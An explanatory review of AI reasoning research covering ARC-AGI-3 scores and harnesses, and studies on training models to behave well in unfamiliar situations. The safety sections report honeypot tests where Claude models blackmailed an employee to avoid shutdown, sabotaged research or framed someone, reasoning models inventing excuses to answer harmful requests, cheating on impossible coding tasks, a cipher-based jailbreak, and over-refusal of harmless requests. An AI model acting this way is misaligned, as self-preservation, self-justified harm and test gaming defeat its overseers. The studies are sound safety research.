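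ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games that have no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one of them, code-named cd82. One action rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. The player sees only a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to discover what the actions do and what the aim is by trying things out.

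The designers avoided letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", and similarities to existing video games. They also considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it.

The score depends on how quickly a player learns the game as well as on whether it wins. If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

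$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Uncompleted levels earn nothing, and later levels count more. A total of 8% therefore doesn't mean the model finished 8% of the games.

### What reasoning changed on the first test

Larger models hardly improved on ARC-AGI-1 between 2020, when GPT-3 scored 0%, and 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%, according to Chollet's figures, quoted in Willison (2024). Then o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The jump is much too large to be chance, since the test used 100 private puzzles (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

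The comparison between o3 and GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles, which made the format familiar, and o3 used far more computation per puzzle. The ARC-AGI-3 paper adds that even the latest models without extended reasoning did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Puzzles of this kind had been on the web for more than six years by then, so having them in the pretraining text is apparently not enough to do well.

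By November 2026, the leading models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and up to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that such scores still show adaptation to new tasks, because it believes that reasoning models have learned the format. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, this much practice makes each one a new instance of a familiar task, even if none has leaked.

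The Foundation's evidence is a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the colours only as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", matching ARC-AGI's colour code. Its training data clearly included ARC-AGI material. But the model could have learned the code from a few web pages, so the trace doesn't show how much it practised or how much of its score came from practice.

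A result from the Foundation's 2026 competition suggests more directly that specialised training can produce relatively high scores. Faisal (2026), in the news report *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. A model that small can't have much general knowledge to draw on. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24%, though on a different set of puzzles.

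For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and made the private ones deliberately different from them.

### From below 1% to 100%

In the early failures on ARC-AGI-3, models could detect what was happening but did not work out how to play. ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the game cd82, Opus identified by its fourth move that one action rotated the container and detected the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 misidentified the same game as a sand simulation or a colour-flooding puzzle. Across the games, the models repeatedly misidentified what they were playing as Tetris, Sokoban, Breakout or another familiar game.

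In another game, Opus completed the first level using a false theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level, where it failed. Zhao and colleagues' letter-string models had likewise reached correct answers through wrong steps that stopped working when the task changed.

Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows percentage scores on the semi-private games, which the Foundation uses to test models through their providers' servers. A harness is software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

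| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

The standard-harness scores in the last three rows come from Faisal. ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses only the standard harness and the adapter, so that score must come from the adapter.

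Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. With the same harness and no adapter, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large improvement.

### What the harness keeps

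A model's weights don't change while it plays, so what it learns about a game exists only in the text and stored reasoning that the harness gives it before the next move. If the harness discards some of this, the model loses some of what it learned.

In July, the standard harness discarded parts of the model's context in two ways, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It kept the model's moves and short visible notes but deleted its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One view of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for at most 42 views.

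OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. Losing its reasoning after each move may also explain why GPT-5.5 kept returning to the question of what type of game it was playing, as ARC Prize had seen in the spring.

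The provider's adapter for Astra makes the same two changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the harnesses at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies. Scores are in per cent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
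| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. Astra may still need reasoning training, because the model has the same trained weights at every setting and can still reason in its visible replies. Visible reasoning could also explain why "none" beats "low" on the standard harness. With private reasoning switched off, the model may reason more in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. Nobody has tested this, but counting the words in the notes at each setting would be a simple start.

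The adapter contains no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers such settings fair if their developers didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. The 99.9% is therefore good evidence that Astra with a general-purpose memory can learn unfamiliar games. With maximum effort and the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The 62.7% score is the relevant one for the narrower claim that the model can learn such games with only its own notes.

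Models can score much higher with a harness built for the test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The weights were the same in all three cases. Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 at higher effort and kept the better result, but that can't account for most of the difference. Much of the method Sol needed came from the harness's designers.

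Harnesses built around particular games carry over unevenly to others. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and the Foundation then tried it on others. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Foundation concludes that success on seen games doesn't translate to unseen ones. That conclusion is too strong, because the game on which the model scored 97.1% was not one of the original three.

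Models can sometimes design their own harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models build one, play five games with it and revise the code twice. Scores across 27 of these series ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Even when a harness worked well, the revisions didn't reliably help on other games or preserve what already worked.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the open competition with an open-weight model that ran offline on one graphics card. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder also used reward training for one of the selected submissions, but credits the result to a combination of many design, inference and training choices.

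Developers may also have trained models specifically for ARC-AGI-3, as with the earlier tests. The Foundation released the first three games for a preview competition in July 2025, and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of generated games that look like them. The Foundation tries to discount such preparation, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models. The private games differ from the public ones, which makes practice less useful, but it could still help. A sudden rise from below 1% to 100% could mean that models had become much better at learning new games, or that developers had begun to train on games of this kind.

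In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of the games but says it is not known how robust this ability is. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations, and doesn't treat the result as proof of general intelligence.

### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics have no known solution for a model to have memorised, unlike test questions, whose designers know the answers. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any single link breaks has a set of closed loops that together cover every link exactly twice. Later in 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of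 prime numbers. Faisal mentions this result together with OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force.

These results are much stronger evidence against mere recall than any of the contamination checks described earlier, but weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar kinds of task. Mathematics is the main subject of reasoning training, so an open conjecture is closer to a very hard version of a trained task, or a new combination of known techniques, than to a new subject.

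The proofs also don't show how reliable the models are, since even a rare success is likely to turn up in thousands of attempts. One correct proof is enough for mathematics, because others can check it. But to credit reasoning training with the discovery, researchers would have to give the base model, without that training, the same number of attempts, tools and human guidance. Otherwise the size of the model or the amount of search could be responsible.

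GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uneven these abilities can be. It solved a famous conjecture, but scored 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games even with OpenAI's preferred settings, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

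## Training on reasons and behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Developers want a model to behave well when it has tools, a goal and an opportunity to do harm, but they can't train it on every such situation. One proposal is to teach the model why a behaviour is right, in the hope that it will behave the same way in situations unlike its training examples.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on Claude, the family of models made by their employer, Anthropic. Their tests are honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In the best known, the model handles a company's email and has a goal of its own. It learns that an employee is about to shut it down and reads in the emails that this employee is having an affair, which it could use as blackmail to save itself. In the other two honeypots, the model can sabotage research or frame someone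 for a crime. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee up to 96% of the time. Most of the training comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three honeypots. Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the tests, so it could not have read about them.

### Near-copies of the test

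Kutasov and colleagues first trained on scenarios very similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model had resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then changed how the model wrote the example answers by adding instructions to its prompt, for instance to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new answers the model still resisted, but it now discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best of these datasets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger version with 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because the results were similar when every dataset had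 8,000 transcripts.

Two published transcripts suggest why the ordinary answers taught so little. In one, written without extra instructions, the model analyses at length how a rival system threatens its goals, then rules out sabotage in a single sentence. In the other, it considers honesty, the rules and the proper channels for a complaint. Training a model to copy the first kind of answer may teach it to refuse, but also gives it practice in looking at everything in terms of its own goals.

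Training on near-copies did not improve results on Anthropic's separate automated assessment, which covers a much wider range of misconduct. The near-copies all share a template, with a strong goal, a threat to that goal and an unethical way to avoid the threat. A model can fit them by learning that this template ends in a refusal. That rule is enough for the honeypots, but it does not help when, for example, the company deploying the model gives it harmful instructions, which was another weakness Anthropic had found in Claude 4. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' models learned to solve puzzles under one set of instructions and ignored any others.

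Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, followed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on near-copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because it was also trained on near-copies. The training data for later models may have included discussion of the test, which attracted a lot of attention. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for failures in newly built scenarios and found that later Claude models still took unauthorised actions in some of them.

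### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset looked quite different from the test. In its conversations, a user asks Claude for advice when they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. The user faces the dilemma, while Claude only gives advice and has nothing to gain. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, wants to let automatic defences act without human approval more often. Claude declines to pick a threshold for acting without approval, asks what caused an earlier automatic response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the measures that are easy to reverse.

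Sonnet 4 did as well on the honeypots after training on 3 million tokens of this "difficult advice" as it did after training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, about 28 times as much data. (The study's introduction says misbehaviour fell to zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%.) The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the separate assessment. This result is more important because neither dataset closely resembled the assessment.

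Training on the advice worked only when the answers were good enough. Claude wrote them with part of its constitution in the prompt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long description of the values and behaviour that the company wants the model to have. Claude then reviewed each conversation against the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this rewrite, a model trained on varied dilemmas with reasonable first-draft answers misbehaved in 19% of runs, barely less than the original 22%. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

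The reasons in these datasets were part of the answer that the user reads. None of the datasets used Claude's extended thinking, the private chain of thought it can write before answering. The experiment therefore tests whether a model learns from explanations, not whether a longer chain of thought makes it behave better.

Anthropic ran this study on its own models, using its own constitution, and also built the separate assessment. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers' models may respond differently.

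### Documents and stories

They also tried teaching the constitution before ordinary chat training. They trained a base model on invented documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large collection of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other honeypots.

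Kutasov and colleagues propose that a model falls back on its pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tools. Given a dramatic plot told through emails, the model may have continued it as a science-fiction writer would. Consistent with this explanation, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

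The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, and models that started out better stayed ahead. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so we don't know whether the improvement would survive heavy reward training on mathematics or code. It is also unclear whether the reasons in the stories matter. The narration explains why characters act as they do, but the team says any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well.

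### Reasoning over written policies

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes a similar claim about models that do reason before answering. It describes a method for teaching a model the company's safety policies and how to apply them. First, a reasoning model with no safety training answers safety-related requests with the relevant policy in its prompt, and its chain of thought refers to that policy. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, so it has to remember the policy. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with rewards from another model that can read the policies.

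In one example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods with a simple letter cipher. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people evade the police, and refuses. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted manipulation better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios. The announcement gives no figures for the claim about generalisation. The comparison with GPT-4o also can't isolate the effect of the policies, because the two models differ in many other ways.

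Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that unsafe behaviour can persist after training on policy-based reasoning. They took this reasoning from seven teacher models and used it to train six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that had no previous reasoning training. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers. When the students answered each request eight times, more than half of the answers were safe for many of the requests they had failed at first.

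The harmful answers seem to come from the student's original behaviour. The trained student's internal state was closer to that of its untrained copy on harmful answers than on safe ones. Choosing the one of eight answers that least resembled the untrained copy cut the success rate of harmful requests by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. This method also cut the rate by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning, so the old behaviour had survived that stage too. These results don't show that o1 has the same problem, because o1 learned from a model of its own kind and not from a different teacher.

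A model's decision may also come before its stated reasons. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open-weight reasoning models at the first token of their thinking. The classifier predicted whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Turning thinking on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests. None of the models gave both fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals with thinking on.

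If this also applies to conduct in honeypots, training on reasons probably works by changing the model's first reaction rather than by giving it something to deliberate with. That would fit Kutasov and colleagues' success without extended thinking. It would also fit the finding in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) that models' stated values and their behaviour in dialogues still diverged when the models reasoned explicitly. Learned safety reasoning also has trouble with harder versions of familiar cases. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that it failed more often as harmful requests became more complex.

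### When reasoning training weakens refusals

Training on mathematics or code can damage safe behaviour even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 harmful requests to several open-weight reasoning models and to the models they were trained from. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. The increase occurred whether the training used imitation, rewards or both.

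The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of them unsafe when asked directly. But in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the chain of thought contained an excuse for complying, such as supposing that someone who wants to steal credit card details must be testing a shop's security. The training data of one of the models, s1.1, contained none of the common phrases for such excuses. The model had applied reasoning learned from mathematics to a new kind of task, using it to justify answering harmful requests.

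The effect is often much smaller, and sometimes absent. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples and tested them on 300 harmful requests. Harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion one. The team did not reproduce the effect in the 14-billion model or in Gemma and Ministral models. But they count the effect only when safety gets worse and reasoning does not, and some of these models did not qualify at least partly because their reasoning got worse. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports a general loss of safety after training on logic and common-sense problems, but on one test the small OLMo2-1B gave 4 to 5 points fewer harmful answers.

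Yong and Bach's s1.1-7B started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as Zhu and colleagues' model but ended up far less safe. How much safety a model loses must therefore depend heavily on the training examples and on how the researchers score the answers.

The damage was easy to repair in at least one case. After Yong and Bach included 50 examples of safety reasoning in s1.1-7B's training, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. Repairs that teach only the refusal can be crude. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-0.6B, with the following results in per cent.

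| Training | Harmful answers (StrongReject) | Harmless requests refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| Refusals without reasoning | 11.8 | 83.6 | 40.6 |
| The model's own safety reasoning | 33.9 | 6.4 | 44.0 |

The harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process, only sound dangerous. A model trained on refusals without reasoning refused nearly all of them. A model trained on safety reasoning distinguished them from harmful requests much better, but it gave more harmful answers. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

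### Explicit reasons or consistent examples

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The model may instead learn from seeing one consistent standard applied in many situations, whether or not anyone explains it. Checking every answer against the same document made the rewritten advice both more consistent and better explained.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested something closer to the second explanation. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations about health, law, business and other subjects. The reward depended on written criteria for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 unfamiliar tests than a model with the same amount of ordinary training, by an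 average of 9.1 points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

The added conversations didn't need to cover a wide range of subjects for the model to improve. When they were only about health, it still did better on 17 of 19 tests and resisted cheating on impossible programming tasks 40.0% of the time, up from 13.6%. The model refused more often after the main training, but it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when refusals were excluded. On the 16 tests that used data from real users, the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. This could mean that the model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, or that those 16 tests left less room for improvement.

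Five comparisons help to separate the two explanations.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies with and without ethical discussion | Kind of situation, right action | The discussion | 3% misbehaviour against 15% |
| Advice with and without the final rewrite | Users' questions | Quality of the answers and their fit with the constitution | About 1% against 19% |
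| Advice against 85 million tokens of near-copies | Ethical discussion, honeypot score | Situation and Claude's role | Advice did better on the separate assessment |
| Safety conversations with and without unused tools | Users' requests | Tools and background instructions | Somewhat faster improvement on honeypots |
| Trait reward against a general helpfulness reward | Conversations | What earns the reward | 7 of 10 tests improved significantly, against none |

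Training on near-copies of the test gives the best evidence that explicit reasons help, but only on that test. Adding ethical discussion to the near-copies did not carry good behaviour over to the separate assessment, so reasons aren't sufficient. Varied situations aren't sufficient either, since training on the unrewritten advice and rewarding general helpfulness had little or no effect. Including unused tools helped slightly, even without added reasons.

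A consistent standard fits all of these results, and Jagadeesh and colleagues' reward shows that such a standard can generalise widely without example explanations to copy. However, some of their traits concern openness about reasoning, so the reward may have encouraged explanations indirectly. Some evidence also suggests that the values themselves need to fit together. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training on one of 66 values changes behaviour on the others, and finds that the similarity of the values in a training target correlates with the model's robustness.

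A decisive experiment would train models on two further versions of the rewritten advice, one that keeps each recommendation but deletes the explanation, and one that explains every answer but draws on principles that conflict from one conversation to the next. If the model trained on bare recommendations still did well on the separate assessment, consistency would be enough. If it did badly and the model trained on conflicting principles did well, the explanations would be responsible for the good performance.

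## Experiments with unseen moral dilemmas

The training described in *Teaching Claude Why* aimed at one company's standard of conduct. Other researchers have trained models to judge moral dilemmas and then tested them on dilemmas not used in training. A program can't check the answer to a dilemma the way it can check a sum, so the researchers have to decide what to reward. One team rewarded agreement with an ethical theory, and another rewarded the quality of the argument.

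### Teaching a model to follow one theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model to decide as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist would. A utilitarian favours the action with the best outcome, a deontologist starts from duties and absolute prohibitions, and a virtue ethicist considers what an action shows about a person's character.

The dilemmas come from MoralChoice, an existing collection of short scenarios with two possible actions. An and Du used the 680 scenarios in which human annotators disagreed about which action was better. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each scenario under each theory by reasoning from the theory's principles and then picking an action. In one scenario, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill the enemy, and the other two labels are to refuse. Many utilitarians would object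 that an army known for killing the wounded makes every war worse. The model therefore learns Claude's reading of each theory, which may differ from a philosopher's.

The three labels disagreed in 171 scenarios. An and Du trained on the first 119 of these and tested on the last 50. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used SFT to teach it to write its reasoning before its decision, and then trained a separate copy for each theory with GRPO. An attempt earned 3 points for the labelled action, lost 1 point for the other action, and lost 3 if the program couldn't identify a decision. Each of the theory's keywords in the reasoning added 0.3 points, up to 2 points for keywords.

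Keywords can't outweigh the decision, since a wrong action with every keyword earns 1 point and a right action with none earns 3. But GRPO compares only the four attempts at each scenario. When all four choose the same action, their rewards differ only by keywords, so training on that scenario teaches the model to use the theory's vocabulary but nothing about which action to choose.

The test prompt doesn't mention any theory. The table gives the alignment scores, which run from 0 to 1 and add up to 1 across the three theories, apart from rounding.

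| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The virtue score fell during training on virtue ethics, so the best score was the one at the start. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics and had little left to learn. However, judging by how often the three sets of labels agree, a model that followed every virtue label would score about 0.8 or more, so there was room to improve.

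### Held-out dilemmas from the same collection

An and Du call their test out-of-distribution, by which they mean only that no scenario appears in both the training and test sets. The test dilemmas come from the same collection as the training dilemmas and have the same two-option format, and the same model labelled them. They are held-out dilemmas, like new three-digit sums after practice on other three-digit sums. The result could still matter, because moral dilemmas differ from one another more than sums do. But it doesn't show that the model would apply the theory to a dilemma with five options, in a long conversation or in a task with tools.

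They also chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test dilemmas. This matters little for the utilitarian score, which peaked at the last training step, step 150. The deontological score peaked at step 75 and then declined, so 0.657 is the highest point of an unstable curve. A fair procedure would choose the checkpoint by its score on a third set of dilemmas.

The experiment also cannot show that the reasoning helped, because every copy wrote its reasoning before deciding. An and Du cite earlier findings that reasoning and reinforcement learning each improve generalisation, and their method uses both, so every copy also had reward training. A copy trained on the same labels without written reasoning might have done just as well.

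### What a score of 0.964 means

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757, but this doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian action in 75.7% more of the dilemmas. An and Du first calculate a raw score s for each theory. Since there are two actions and normally one carries the theory's label, s is in effect the share of dilemmas in which the model picks the labelled action. They then pass the three raw scores through a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into shares of 1:

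$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{g} e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly the formula exaggerates differences, and An and Du define it only as a positive number. The published scores put a limit on it. Dividing the utilitarian score by the deontological one removes the sum, which leaves

$$\frac{0.964}{0.014} \approx 69 = e^{(s_U - s_D)/\tau}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_U - s_D \approx 4.23\,\tau$$

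Raw scores lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1, and the temperature τ can be at most about 0.24. The table shows the difference between two raw scores, in percentage points, that each published score would correspond to at that limit and at three lower temperatures.

| τ | Before training: virtue over utilitarian | Utilitarian copy: utilitarian over deontological | Deontological copy: deontological over utilitarian |
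|---|---|---|---|
| 0.236 | 25 | 100 | 21 |
| 0.15 | 16 | 63 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 42 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 21 | 5 |

The score of 0.964 therefore fits a model that took the utilitarian side in every test dilemma. At τ = 0.10, it fits equally well a model that did so in only 66% of them and had raw scores of 24% for deontology and 28% for virtue ethics. The deontological result is weaker at any temperature. The deontological copy's choices matched the deontological labels at most 21 points more often than the utilitarian ones, or about 11 dilemmas out of 50. Publishing the three raw scores would remove the uncertainty.

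Even a high raw score might come from a much simpler rule than utilitarianism, such as always picking the second option. In the label counts that An and Du publish, the second option is the utilitarian choice in 281 of the 680 scenarios, the virtuous choice in 192 and the deontological choice in 171. Scenarios in which all three theories agree add equally to these counts, so the utilitarian surplus must come from the scenarios with disagreement, of which there are also 171. In those, a model that always picked the second option would match the utilitarian label about 64 percentage points more often than the deontological one (110/171) and 52 points more often than the virtue one (89/171).

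At τ = 0.15, such a model would score about 0.96, 0.01 and 0.03 for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, almost the same as the utilitarian copy. This doesn't prove that the copy learned to pick the second option. The match depends on the temperature, on the 50 test dilemmas resembling the rest, and on the options always appearing in the same order. In the published examples, the second option is also the more drastic one (kill, shoot, assist in a suicide), so the copy may have learned to prefer drastic action, which is a rule about content rather than position. Swapping the two options at test time would distinguish these possibilities.

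The same explanation doesn't fit the deontological copy. A model that always picked the first option would score far higher on virtue ethics than on utilitarianism, but this copy scored higher on utilitarianism.

### Rewarding the argument

Agreement with a label doesn't measure the quality of a model's reasons, so some researchers reward the reasoning itself. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with detailed marking criteria written by people. The reward is the weighted share of desirable criteria that an answer meets, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. Training with DAPO, a GRPO variant, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on practical dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67. However, the training and the test used the same benchmark, and the rewards came from a small judge model trained to imitate GPT-5's marking. A model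 can improve on such a test by learning which considerations the criteria usually list.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) went further and tested their model on quite different material. They took their training dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. A large model extracted each conflict and wrote the situation and two duties as logical statements. A logic solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Each became five training prompts, each asking for an argument from a different ethical framework.

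Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google, wrote eight arguments for each prompt. The same model then compared every pair in both orders, 56 comparisons in all, and the arguments that won more often received a higher reward. If its preference changed when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. No one told the model which action was right. The premise was that learning to argue well would also teach the model to judge well.

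The experiments used three outside benchmarks. On MoralChoice, they tested whether the model gave the same verdict when the two options swapped places. ELEPHANT contains 1,391 posts in which people ask for everyday advice. It measures whether a model hedges, accepts the writer's framing, and sides with whoever tells the story, even when both parties to a conflict tell it in turn. In MORABLES, the model chooses the moral of a fable from five answers. The table gives the results as percentages.

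| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas) | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice is indirect (ELEPHANT) | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story (ELEPHANT) | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the writer's framing (ELEPHANT) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral (MORABLES) | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model's verdicts became more consistent and direct, but no better justified. They favoured the narrator about as often as before, its answers challenged the narrator's assumptions less, and it performed slightly worse on fables.

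A change in the style of the answers may explain this. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more frequent over the two passes through the training dilemmas, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature the team measured. This happened under all five frameworks, so the model had learned a style rather than an ethical doctrine. Dilemmas invented by a model instead of taken from novels produced nearly the same style.

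De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues propose that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict accepts the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. The logic solver had checked that each conflict was real, but nothing in the training checked how the model resolved it or penalised a false assumption. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but a comparison without training fits it. Four selected examples in the prompt reduced the untrained model's changed verdicts to 2.1% and its siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but it then accepted the writer's framing in 29.0% of posts.

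The trained model's steadiness in one role also didn't carry over to judging other people's arguments. Its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

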